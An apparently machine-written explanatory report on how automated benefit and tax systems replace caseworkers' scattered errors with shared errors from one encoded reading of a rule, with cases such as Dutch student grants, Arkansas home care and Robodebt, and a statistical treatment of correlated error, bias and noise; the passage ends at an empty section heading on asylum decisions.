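# Correlated error when one encoded interpretation replaces many caseworkers

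## Individual officials, software, and two kinds of error

Public agencies apply general rules to very large numbers of people to decide who qualifies for a benefit, how much tax a household owes, or whether a student gets a grant. For most of the history of the welfare state, a caseworker made each of these decisions. This was an official who applied the rules to one person's facts. In many programmes, software now does this work. It applies an encoded interpretation, meaning one reading of a legal rule that the software's designers chose, to every case.

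Different caseworkers make at least partly different mistakes, while a mistake in an encoded interpretation affects every case that the misread rule covers. Statisticians call errors that occur together correlated, and the correlation matters separately from the number of errors. Two agencies can make the same number of mistakes in a year but face quite different problems if one agency's mistakes are unrelated and the other's all have a single cause.

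### What a caseworker decides

The standard account of such officials is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of American schools, police forces, lower courts and welfare offices. Lipsky defines street-level bureaucrats as public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in their work. In *Dimensions of Discretion*, Hupe (2013) distinguishes how lawyers, economists, sociologists and political scientists use the word "discretion". The legal sense, which he takes from Hawkins, fits benefit decisions best. It defines discretion as the space between legal rules in which an official may choose. Under a statute, an applicant may have to be employable, or a student's grant may depend on whether the parents are "unwilling to pay", and an official has to decide whether a particular applicant or family meets the condition.

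Lipsky's main claim is that such decisions add up to the agency's policy, whatever the legislature wrote. He thought officials' discretion had limits, since politicians and senior administrators set benefit levels and eligibility categories, and welfare clerks worked under fairly close supervision. But the regulations in most American welfare departments were so long and changed so often that nobody could expect clerks to follow more than the basic rules. Much of the work also required responding to circumstances that no rule-writer had foreseen.

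Adding rules did not necessarily help. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, told staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many employees disliked the rule. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, interpreted the provisions for exceptions very generously, and found some files while others stayed lost. Variation in how officials apply a rule therefore includes favouritism as well as good judgment.

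Lipsky wrote in his preface that Americans were "not prepared as a society to abandon decisions about people" to machines. Within six years, the Dutch government had done something close to that for student grants.

### From officials to system designers

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) trace how the Dutch caseworker disappeared. In the old grants department, officials personally decided who deserved money and how much. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Sometimes the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

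The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Each time it automated a step, it had to standardise the steps before it, because a letter template, for example, needs a fixed list of categories. By the early 1980s an official could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed result. After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer made and printed the decision, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected. From the mid-1990s students increasingly entered the data themselves.

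Speeding fines changed in the same way. A Dutch police officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the system that began in 1990, a camera photographed the number plate, a central office sent a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis call the old form a street-level bureaucracy. In what they call a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but a program leads them to the result. In a system-level bureaucracy, no official handles ordinary cases. Discretion remains, because someone must decide what a vague term means before a program can apply it. System designers, in-house lawyers and IT staff make that choice, and Bovens and Zouridis regard them as the successors of the street-level bureaucrats. The designers' interpretation applies to every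 case, whereas a caseworker's applied only to the cases that caseworker handled.

Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, judge that software made large agencies faster and in many respects fairer, because the prejudices of individual officials no longer affected the allocation of benefits. The 2002 article also cites Dutch research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when an expert system supported the whole decision. Most of the errors they found arose where the system covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. Software may well be better than officials on average, and the concern about correlated error does not depend on its being worse.

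Computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014, in a scheme with just under 2 million claimants, and by the mid-2010s they decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens filed each year, according to Zouridis and colleagues. These are favourable cases for automation, and both works limit their claims to agencies that process routine decisions in bulk. Laws with an if/then structure are easy to encode, unlike laws that only list interests for an official to weigh.

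The evidence is more mixed outside such agencies. Putri and Syahrina's *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* reviews 21 case studies published between 2020 and 2025. It finds that automation narrowed officials' discretion most in labour market administration, while police kept most of theirs, though the policing finding rests on a single study. The division of work between officials and software may also be changing. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, describes understaffed American state agencies that are trying out artificial intelligence on benefit claims. One agency claimed that its system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules.

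### One wage rule, fifty officials, one program

To illustrate the difference between the two kinds of error, suppose a country pays unemployed people 300 a week, and the statute requires the benefit office to subtract half of any earnings above 100 in that week. The calculation is simple for someone with a steady part-time job that pays 160 a week, because the office subtracts 30 and pays 270 every week.

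Now take a claimant with irregular wages. She worked for four weeks at 400 a week, then had no work for four weeks, and claimed the benefit for those four idle weeks. Her employer has sent the office a single figure, 1,600 for the whole eight weeks. Suppose that on the correct reading wages belong to the week in which the person did the work. She earned nothing in the weeks she claimed for, so the office owes her the full 300 each time, 1,200 in all. An official in a hurry might instead divide 1,600 by eight, treat her as earning 200 every week, and take off 50 each time. She would then get 1,000, which is 200 too little. (Averaging of roughly this sort lay behind Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme.)

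An office of fifty officials might decide 1,000 claims like hers, twenty each. Most of the officials ask for payslips and count week by week, but three have always averaged instead. One official misreads a payslip, another forgets about the 100, and a third feels sorry for a claimant and overlooks some wages. Some of these mistakes cost claimants money and some cost the state. This is scattered error, meaning mistakes that differ from official to official and case to case. A checker who finds one wrong decision learns something about that claim, and perhaps about that official, but very little about other officials' decisions.

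If one program replaces the fifty officials, its designer has to decide what "in that week" means when the employer supplies only a total for a longer period. Suppose he chooses the average, because the employers' figures arrive in that form and the formula needs nothing else. The program then treats all 1,000 claims the way the three bad officials treated their sixty. This is shared error, the same mistake repeated in every case of a kind because one program, rule or instruction decides them all. Here the mistake affects only people whose earnings are uneven. The part-timer on a steady 160 still gets exactly 270, since her average is the same as her weekly wage. Had the designer chosen the correct reading, the program would have applied it to all 1,000 claims, which no office of fifty people could be expected to match.

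Real offices fall somewhere between these extremes. The three officials who always average each repeat the same error across their own cases. If head office had instructed all fifty officials to average, they would have produced much the same result as the program. Colleagues also consult each other. Hupe quotes a French welfare employee, from a study by Dubois, who says that staff with doubts about a file ask each other "What would you do?" before they go to a manager. Measurements of how much officials differ come later in this report. With software, nobody reads the individual file, so nobody has the chance to interpret the rule differently.

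### Three sources of error in automated decisions

An automated decision may be wrong because the designer misread the law. The averaging program, for example, works exactly as its designer intended, but the designer had misunderstood the law. A real case is the Dutch student grants system. Bovens and Zouridis mention in passing that the administrative court did not accept the interpretation of the travel expenses scheme that the designers had built into the algorithm.

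A programmer can also accidentally depart from a sound reading of a rule. In the invented office, the designer specifies week-by-week counting above 100, and the programmer types 10. Something similar seems to have happened in Denmark, where a private consultancy built a tool to apply a rule about how many hours welfare recipients had worked in the previous year. Many recipients found that a software error had cut their benefits, and municipalities had to check every case by hand, which took thirty minutes to three hours each. This account comes from *The algorithmic administration*, an explainer by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. The explainer does not describe the fault further, so the phrase "software error" is the only basis for classifying it as a slip.

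Finally, the reading and the code can both be right while the facts are wrong, as when the employer's 1,600 belongs to another person with the same surname. Dutch agencies run this risk on a large scale because they use one another's records. The child benefit office learns of births from the municipal register. The tax authority gets wage data from employers, works out a person's official income, and passes the figure to other agencies that run means-tested schemes. Zouridis and colleagues found that agencies mostly take in such data without checking their substance, sometimes reuse figures whose definitions match only roughly, and rely on citizens to report errors. In the systems they studied, staff who withdrew a decision could not delete its coded record, only add a note that it was inaccurate.

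From outside, a misreading and a slip can be hard to tell apart. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argues that programmers inevitably alter rules when they put them into code, in ways that the courts and the public cannot review. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) covers wrong rules in American benefit systems and attributes them more often to mistake or inattention. A programmer who divides a total to get a weekly figure, without knowing that the statute settles the question, has arguably both misread the rule and made a slip. Inspecting the program may not resolve this either, since in the Dutch tax and child benefit systems even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the surrounding administrative process.

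What follows deals mainly with wrong readings, because they replace caseworkers' differing judgments when an agency automates a rule. Slips are also useful evidence, because a slip in the program recurs in every case that reaches the faulty line, just as a misreading does. Data errors have to be judged individually, because some are isolated and others are shared. An employer who types a wrong figure harms one person, an isolated mistake like those a tired clerk makes. A data feed that supplies pay before tax where the rule requires pay after tax causes a shared error that affects everyone in the feed.

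Replacing scattered error with shared error may change detection, harm and redress. Detection depends on who is in a position to notice that an office is getting a whole class of cases wrong, and on whether the uniformity of the mistake makes it easier or harder to see. Harm depends on how many people the error reaches before somebody stops it, how much each of them loses, and whether it matters that the losses fall on one group of claimants. As for redress, the woman with the irregular wages can appeal against her own decision and win back her 200, but most of the 999 other claimants may not know that anything went wrong, and someone has to decide what the agency owes them and who must find them.

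## How one reading of a rule comes to decide every case

The designer in the invented benefit office chose to average wages, but a real agency might adopt averaging without anyone deciding that it is the law. Agencies usually turn a statute into software in stages, with different people making small choices at each one. The wage rule example shows where a reading enters and why the staff who later use the program have trouble seeing it.

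### From the statute to the letter

The legislature writes the statute, which is public and includes the words "in that week". Its drafters were thinking of people paid weekly and did not mention employers who report one total for eight weeks.

The agency's policy staff run into that gap when they write guidance. One of them knows that many employers report totals, and adds a line to a policy note saying that staff may spread a total evenly over the period. A caseworker who has payslips can still count week by week. The agency keeps the note in its files, where a persistent lawyer could find it.

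The next step is the written specification from which programmers work. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for legislation, describes how French agencies produce one. The legal department turns the statutes into a detailed specification in ordinary language, which has to settle every interpretation the program will need. The IT department then turns the specification into code, often without going back to the statute. In the invented office, the lawyer who drafts the specification has to remove the policy note's "may", because the programmer needs to know what the program should do each time. She writes that weekly earnings equal the total divided by the number of weeks. This turns a permission into an instruction, and she has no particular reason to record why.

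The programmer then makes choices of his own. Some employers leave the number of weeks blank, which the specification does not cover. The program needs a number to divide by, so he puts in four, because most employers he knows of pay monthly. Lawyers who cannot read code will not find out. In *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, Merigoux (2022) calls this general difficulty a specification problem. Because the machine cannot reason about law, the programmer has to make sure that the program captures the law's letter and intent. A programmer who has only the specification can at best make the program match it.

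Figures that change every year, such as the 300 and the 100, are usually stored in a table outside the code so that an administrator can update them without a programmer. The 4 may well be stored there too. A new administrator who opens the table sees a column of numbers and cannot tell that the 100 comes from the statute and the 4 from a programmer's guess.

The program processes all the claims overnight in one batch. Nobody makes any choices at this stage, and the record it leaves depends on whether anyone asked for one. *The Automated Administrative State* reports that American benefit systems lacked audit trails, logs that could be used to reconstruct the reason for a decision.

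Finally, a template produces the letter. The claimant reads that her weekly earnings were 200 and that she will get 250. If she telephones, the official sees the same 200 on his screen in a box marked "weekly earnings" and will probably assume the employer reported it. By this point a legal interpretation looks like a fact about the claimant, and an official would not think to question it unless he suspected that the figure depended on an interpretation.

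Some of this predates computers. The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky points out in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the American government's tax forms already turn tax law into algorithms, and that they are not a direct translation of it. In her view, tax software does not formalise the statutes in any meaningful way. A clerk who follows a paper form also applies somebody else's reading, but he has both the form and the person's papers in front of him and can notice when they do not fit.

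### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Traffic law looks easy to automate because a car is either above the speed limit or not. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested this with 52 programmers, using speeds that a sensor had recorded from a late-model car over an hour-long commute. Each programmer worked alone to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, an account of the study on the Uehiro Centre's Oxford ethics blog. Some were told to follow the letter of the law and others its intent, while another group had a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) and Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

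For the same drive, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. Traffic law assumes that a police officer catches a driver once, but a sensor takes readings continuously. The programmers therefore had to decide whether a stretch of speeding was one offence or many, and whether its length made it worse. If a sensor took one reading a second, for illustration, ten minutes above the limit would be one offence under one interpretation of the law and 600 under another. The programmers also had to decide whether to allow any leeway, since the car went over the limit on hills even with the cruise control set exactly at it, and police usually ignore a few miles per hour of speeding.

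The most extreme of these programs would not stay in service long, because drivers would complain if they received 600 fines for one trip. Less extreme choices are more likely to remain in use. If a driver drops below the limit for two seconds and then speeds up again, a program that treats this as a new offence will double his fine, and he may well pay both tickets without wondering why there are two. The programmers had no legal training and all worked from a single drive, so the differences between their programs are a poor guide to what a traffic authority's own staff would produce. They do show that people can write very different programs from the same short rule and the same measurements. An agency would normally put only one of the 52 programs into service, although engineers in some fields run several separately written programs and take the majority answer.

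A careful specification moves the choice of reading from the programmer to whoever writes the specification. This is an improvement if that person knows the law and the programmer understands the specification.

### Bankruptcy law, with and without a lawyer

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, watched people turn law into code. Scholars who study faulty legal software tend to blame either laws that are too vague to encode or programmers who know too little law, so they recommend choosing clear statutes and putting a lawyer on the team. Escher and colleagues had found little evidence on whether either remedy worked.

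Fifteen teams received the same excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code. Bankruptcy cancels many debts so that people can start again, but under the excerpt, debts arising from fraud and debts for child support or alimony survive it. So does student aid that has to be repaid, unless repaying it would cause "undue hardship". A person may owe several of these debts at once, and courts agree that each type must be considered separately.

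Five of the teams were computer scientists working alone, four were pairs of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student, for a total of 25 people. The teams had up to five hours to build a small web tool that asked users about their situation and predicted whether the provision applied to them, and they could look things up online. Escher and colleagues could follow each choice from conversation to program using screen recordings, transcripts, and copies of the code saved every thirty seconds.

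Two of the fifteen tools handled the three types of debt correctly, one from the nine teams without a law student and one from the six teams with one. Several teams without a law student thought the provision let people wipe out debts from fraud by enrolling in school. (One participant remarked that this did not seem right but seemed to be what the text said.) Others thought nobody who had ever paid child support could file for bankruptcy. Their tools stopped asking questions once a user mentioned child support, so a user who also had student loans would never learn that the loans might be cancelled.

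The law students mostly understood the statute, and none of them gave wrong information when discussing it directly. The errors arose as teams turned that understanding into code. In five of the six mixed teams, the law student drew up an outline or flowchart for the partner to program from. These documents were often vague. Some did not make clear whether the tool should stop after a "yes" or go on to the next question, and one flowchart ended as soon as a user reported a debt from fraud. The computer scientists still treated the documents as authoritative, even resisting corrections that their partners made aloud. When one law student noticed that the program jumped to the wrong question, the partner answered that he did not know the logic behind it and that "if there's a problem, the problem's with the questions", and the team changed nothing. In half of the mixed teams, the law student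 took no part in testing.

The French procedure has the same weak point, but the two sides work in different departments and the document between them is much longer. As a remedy, *Catala* proposes that lawyers and programmers work together on one file that holds the legal text beside the code, with the lawyers as reviewers. The one successful mixed team had worked in a similar way. Its members kept returning to the statute together, and the law student asked how the code worked and ended up writing instructions in a form close to code.

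Five of the six mixed teams tightened the "undue hardship" rule to get clear-cut categories. American courts use two tests, one stricter than the other, and half of the mixed teams built in only the stricter one, partly because it was more specific. Many of the law students also replaced the test's "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, which is easy to program, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who were not poor by that measure. Among the teams without a law student, six asked users whether they faced undue hardship, two borrowed a definition from disability law that concerned employers, and one left the exception out, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to cancel.

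Escher and colleagues also asked participants whether they would let court clerks without legal training record the tool's output as the outcome of a case. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists said they would, but none of the six law students did. People who build a wrong reading of a rule into software seem poorly placed to notice it.

The participants were students working for an afternoon, in conditions that Escher and colleagues compare to those of legal hackathons and small nonprofits rather than firms with large budgets and years of revisions. Six mixed teams are also too few to tell whether adding a lawyer helps a little. Still, the results suggest that neither choosing a clear rule nor adding a lawyer is enough by itself. Government systems are not always built more carefully. Escher and colleagues, citing Citron, note that contractors often leave testing out of their proposals so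 that they can bid lower.

### Colorado, Arkansas and the court record

Citron's article argued that programmers alter rules when they encode them, and gave an example from Colorado, where the state's benefits system asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars". According to Escher and colleagues, who take the case from Citron, the word appeared nowhere in the law or the administrative material that supplemented it. Someone therefore added the question during development, and it became part of applying for food assistance in the state. An official who saw it among the many questions the law did require would need to know the regulations well to notice that it did not belong.

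In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the hours of home care for disabled and older people in ARChoices, a programme under Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. According to PA Times, a publication for public administrators, some people lost about 43 percent of their care. For them, the hours could determine whether they were able to bathe or go on living at home. The code mishandled certain diagnoses, so people with the same condition were exposed to the same mistake, whoever assessed them.

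*The Automated Administrative State* recounts that Arkansas officials could not explain how the system reached its results. The people who sued the state found errors that the officials had missed, and a court ordered the state to stop using the system. As in the last stage of the wage office example, the agency saw the number of hours but no longer knew which choices had produced it. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020), a report on such lawsuits, observes that governments often introduce these tools without much public debate and that the tools are very hard to understand once in operation. *The Automated Administrative State* also found that New York officials were still using the Arkansas algorithm after the litigation, despite its clear deficiencies. An agency that adopts another's program also adopts the other agency's interpretations,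 and may know even less about who made them.

In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, published in September 2025, Gules-Guctas analysed the files of 71 federal and state lawsuits over algorithm-based decisions on disability, unemployment and food benefits. The decisions departed from the law where flawed data, problematic design choices or the inherent limits of a system had distorted the translation of statute into code. The averaging formula would count as a design choice. Gules-Guctas concludes that such errors are not isolated or purely technical, and that agencies need combined legal, organisational and technical oversight instead of repairs after the event. Her sample includes only disputes that reached a court, so it cannot be used to estimate how often benefit systems go wrong. It probably leaves out misreadings that cost each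 person too little to sue over, or that nobody recognised.

A shared program does not guarantee uniform decisions, because people still supply its facts and act on its results. In 2011 Los Angeles introduced a system that scored homeless people's need for housing from their answers to a survey. Pääkkönen, in *Bureaucratic routines and error management in algorithmic systems*, draws on Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018) to describe how its use varied. Some agencies interviewed applicants formally, while others interviewed them in night shelters, where people knew the staff and would talk about drug use or violence, which counted towards the score. The same person could therefore score low at one agency and high at another. Officials also disagreed about what a high score meant. In some areas it more or less guaranteed the applicant a flat, while in others staff took it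 as a sign that the applicant could not live independently and refused them housing. Every agency used the same points for each answer, so a mistake in the points would have affected all of them, in addition to the differences in how they interviewed.

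## The arithmetic of scattered and shared error

Three quantities are enough to compare scattered and shared error numerically. N is the number of cases, p is the error rate (the chance that any one decision is wrong), and ρ (rho) is the error correlation, which measures how strongly an error in one case predicts an error in another. ρ is normally between 0 and 1.

### Deriving the variance

If each wrong decision scores 1 and each right decision scores 0, the number of errors is the sum of the scores. Each score averages p, the probability of error, so the expected number of errors in N decisions is Np. Correlation does not affect this figure, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages.

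Correlation does affect how far the actual number strays from Np. Statisticians measure this with the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation. One score has variance p(1 − p). The variance of a sum equals all the separate variances plus a covariance, a measure of how far two scores move together, for every ordered pair of different cases. There are N cases and N(N − 1) such pairs, and by the definition of correlation each pair has covariance ρp(1 − p). Adding these up gives

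variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori give the first version of the formula in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, with loan defaults in mind. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) gives the second, for counts of events in an epidemic. Medical researchers call the bracket the design effect. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients* uses it to work out how many more people a trial needs when it recruits whole clinics instead of individuals. The design effect also determines how many files an auditor has to check.

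Because the bracket multiplies ρ by N − 1, a tiny correlation can account for most of the result when the caseload is large. If one decision is wrong, the chance that another is wrong rises from p to p + (1 − p)ρ. With p at 2% and ρ at 0.01, that chance rises to just under 3%.

### 100,000 decisions with a 2% error rate

Suppose an office makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 2% of them wrong on average. The expected number of errors is 2,000 in every row of this table.

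| How the errors are related | Standard deviation | A typical year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | about 44 | close to 2,000 errors |
| ρ = 0.01 within each of fifty officials' cases, none between officials | about 200 | close to 2,000 errors |
| ρ = 0.01 between all cases | about 1,400 | anything from a few hundred to several thousand |
| 20% chance that the code is wrong for a tenth of cases | 4,000 | no errors, or 10,000 |
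| ρ = 1 | 14,000 | no errors, or 100,000 |

With independent errors, the variance is 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 1,960, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 44. The office would make between 1,910 and 2,090 mistakes in about nineteen years out of twenty.

A correlation of 0.01 between all cases makes the standard deviation about thirty times as large, or about 1,400 errors. One way to explain this figure is to treat the error rate itself as uncertain, as Hisakado and his co-authors do in one of their models. In some years the rules are confusing or the data poor, and everyone's error rate goes up. If the rate averages 2% but typically lies 1.4 percentage points above or below that, the correlation is 0.01, and 1.4% of 100,000 cases is 1,400.

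Values of this size are common. In *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* (2020), Stuart, Becque and colleagues reviewed 17 medical trials and found a median correlation of 0.016 between patients of the same general practice. They also cite an earlier analysis of 1,039 such estimates, with an overall figure of 0.01. These estimates mostly concern health outcomes, not official mistakes, so they only suggest that nobody should assume ρ is exactly zero.

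The number of cases whose errors are correlated matters as much as the strength of the correlation. If each of fifty officials decides 2,000 cases and errors are correlated only among cases decided by the same official, then 2,000 replaces 100,000 in the bracket and the standard deviation is only about 200. Forty-nine out of fifty pairs of cases involve two different officials, so their errors are uncorrelated. A program, or an instruction from head office to all fifty officials, correlates the errors in every pair.

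The last row is the extreme case, with a 2% chance that every decision is wrong and a 98% chance that none is. Programs seldom get every rule wrong, so the row above it is more realistic. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the designer misread a rule covering a tenth of all cases, and that the program makes no other errors. The mean is still 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000, and the standard deviation is 10,000 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 4,000, but in any year the office makes either no errors or 10,000. If the cases covered by the rule are not known in advance, the average correlation between any two cases is about 0.08, so finding one wrong decision raises the chance that another randomly chosen one is wrong from 2% to 10%.

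Handling more cases removes only part of the variance in such an office's error rate. If each of N decisions is wrong with probability p, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance is the sum of (1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/N, which shrinks as N grows, and ρp(1 − p), which does not. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) calls the second part a floor. The study gave seven AI language models the same 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's behaviour that the gap between the price and the asset's true value did not explain. This part had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of such models could not bring it below 0.010. A panel of similar models, however large, is therefore equivalent to only a limited number of independent judges.

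### The same claimant every month

Many benefits involve a fresh decision each month, so errors can also be correlated within one person's file. If every monthly decision has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the claimant has about a 22% chance (1 − 0.98^12) of at least one mistake in a year. Two mistakes in the same year are uncommon, and twelve are practically impossible.

If a program encodes a rule incorrectly for a class of claimants, all twelve of their monthly decisions in a year are wrong. Suppose an office has 100,000 claimants and makes 1.2 million monthly decisions a year, of which 24,000 are wrong. If the errors are independent, they fall on about 21,500 people, of whom only about 150 have more than two. If the program instead encodes the rule incorrectly for 2,000 people, there are still 24,000 errors, but they all fall on those 2,000 people. If each error costs the claimant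 50, most of the people harmed in the first case lose 50 over the year, while everyone harmed in the second loses 600.

Independence is a generous assumption about human officials here. One who renews a claim by copying last month's figures will repeat last month's mistake.

Applying to a second office also helps less when the offices share errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) makes this point about firms that use similar algorithms to decide who gets an offer. If two offices each wrongly refuse 2% of applicants, independently, then both will refuse 40 applicants in 100,000. If both offices run the same program, they will wrongly refuse the same 2,000, and applying to the second office won't help any of them.

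### Bias and noise

So far decisions have counted as either right or wrong, but a payment can also be wrong by a small or a large amount. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, divides errors in amounts into bias and noise, and illustrates them with teams firing at a target. A team is biased if its shots all land in the same spot away from the centre, so one could predict where its next shot will go. If the shots land all over the target, the team is noisy.

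Bias is the average of the errors and noise is their standard deviation. Every error is then the bias plus a deviation that averages zero. When one squares this sum and takes the average, the cross term disappears, which leaves

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman calls the equation "completely trivial" but extremely important, because it makes noise as serious a source of inaccuracy as bias. He suspects that noise is often the larger of the two. He suggests replacing fairly simple judgments with a rule or an algorithm, such as the Apgar score, a short checklist for judging the health of newborn babies.

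For a benefit office, one has to apply the equation to each claim separately, imagining that many officials decide it. Suppose that in the invented office, an official's weekly payment on any claim is equally likely to be 20 too high or 20 too low. The bias is then zero and the mean squared error is 400. The averaging program has zero noise on every claim. It underpays claimants with uneven earnings, who make up a tenth of the caseload, by 50 a week, and pays everyone else correctly. Its mean squared error is 2,500 for that tenth and zero for the rest, an average of 250.

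The program has therefore cut total error by more than a third, but all of the remaining error is shared, whereas none was before. An agency that reports only the reduction will have good figures. Most claimants do gain from the change, but for people with uneven earnings, squared error has risen from 400 to 2,500.

The officials' overpayments and underpayments nearly cancel out in the treasury's accounts, whereas the program's errors add up, at 50 a week for each person it underpays. But a claimant who is underpaid by 20 is still 20 short when someone else is overpaid by 20. Squaring the error on each claim prevents these offsetting errors from being counted as accuracy.

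Whether an official's habit counts as bias or noise depends on how many colleagues share it. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) makes this point about psychological biases in cancer doctors. The three officials who always average wages add mostly noise to the office as a whole, because the other forty-seven do not average. If all fifty did, the habit would be pure bias.

Automation can also reduce both bias and noise. Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023) discusses bail research by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an algorithm outperformed judges because it was less biased and had no noise. Judges did especially badly with the highest-risk defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the strictest judges could keep the current reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, sees the same promise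 for government agencies but warns that an algorithm can encode discrimination if its data or target contains it. That bias would affect every decision, and no noise would obscure it.

An ordinary program always gives the same answer to the same facts, so it has no noise. AI language models can answer the same question differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split these models' errors in the same way, using a version of the equation for multiple-choice questions in which bias means a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer. Within Qwen3, a family of models of different sizes, the larger models made fewer mistakes, but on easy questions a larger share of their mistakes were consistent. On the hardest questions that share, if anything, fell, though the trend was unclear. Routine benefit claims are presumably more like the easy questions, so an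 agency that moves to a larger model may make fewer errors but repeat a larger share of them. The number of repeated errors need not rise, because the total is smaller.

### When correlation matters to a neutral planner

If a planner treats all claimants alike, has no preference between officials and software, and wants only to minimise the expected number of wrong decisions, she has no reason to care about ρ, since it does not appear in Np. A program that averages 1,900 errors is then better than officials who average 2,000, even if it makes no errors in many years and a very large number in a few. This position is reasonable when each error does the same damage however many others there are, the agency can correct as many as it finds, and no claimant suffers more than one.

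Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a similar argument about hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or many, and the choice affects only who those ten are. But this argument depends on the number of jobs being fixed. A benefit office has no such quota, so the number of people it wrongly refuses can be zero in one year and 10,000 in the next.

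The planner's view changes if harm grows faster than the number of errors. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, give an example in which one person has a 1/2 chance of dying and another has a 1/4 chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.75 whether or not the risks are correlated. The chance that both die is 1/8 if the risks are independent, but can be anywhere from zero to 1/4 if they are not. They prove that with two people, raising the correlation without changing either person's risk makes the outcome worse for anyone who thinks two deaths are more than twice as bad as one. They add that it is not obvious society should think so.

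In some fields, costs do grow this way. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) models farms that take advice from the same system, so they all use too much fertiliser or too little at the same time. The cost in the model rises with the square of the total imbalance. If wrong benefit decisions worked like that, the expected harm would be proportional to the square of the mean number of errors plus the variance. That sum is about 4 million for the officials with independent errors and 20 million for the program with a 20% chance of 10,000 errors. The planner would choose the program only if the chance of the misreading were about 4% or less, so that it averaged at most about 400 errors, a fifth of the officials' 2,000.

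The agency's limited capacity to review decisions is a more plausible reason to worry about shared error than the idea that harm grows with the square of the number of claimants affected. One person's missing rent does not usually depend on a stranger's. Suppose the agency can correct 3,000 wrong decisions a year. The officials' 2,000 scattered errors always stay within that limit, so in principle it can correct them all. With the program there is a 20% chance of 10,000 errors, of which 7,000 would remain uncorrected, an average of 1,400 a year. But a programmer can sometimes correct a shared error for everyone at once, and the limit would then matter much less.

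The mean, standard deviation and correlation together do not determine how bad the worst years are. Bernard and colleagues warn that correlations between pairs are not enough to describe the risks of more than two people, and the review example supports this. Suppose a second office makes about 1,840 errors in almost every year but has a 1 in 600 chance each year of getting all 100,000 decisions wrong. Its mean is again 2,000, its standard deviation 4,000 and its average correlation 0.08, the same as for the program. With the same capacity for review, it leaves an average of only about 160 errors a year uncorrected, nearly all of them from the rare year in which every decision is wrong, which most of its staff will never see.

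The planner may also care about who bears the errors. Ralph Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) shows that the expected number of deaths does not reflect how evenly a risk is spread, and that a preference for spreading it evenly conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes. His result assumes independent risks, and the conflict disappears in the benefit office. With scattered errors, every claimant faces the same 2% risk and the total number of errors is almost constant. If the program's errors are concentrated in the rule on uneven earnings, claimants with uneven earnings face a 20% risk, everyone else faces none, and the total varies far more. A planner with either concern would prefer the scattered errors if the average number is the same.

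People seem to dislike variable totals when asked about such choices. A later note, also titled *Equity and Public Risk*, compares the certain loss of one unidentified life among N people with an independent 1/N risk of death for each of them. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but the second option could kill several people or nobody. Most respondents showed catastrophe aversion, which favours the certain loss. Deaths are a poor guide to benefit errors, because an agency can reverse many of those errors by paying the money back. But a family underpaid for twelve months in a row may have lost its home by the time it is repaid, so the concentration of errors matters to that family even if the planner is indifferent to the total.

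## How consistent human officials are, and which errors they share

The examples so far have had to assume how strongly officials' errors are correlated. Evidence about real officials shows that they can decide similar cases very differently, but also that an entire agency's staff can make the same mistake for years without software imposing it.

### Asylum decisions in the United States

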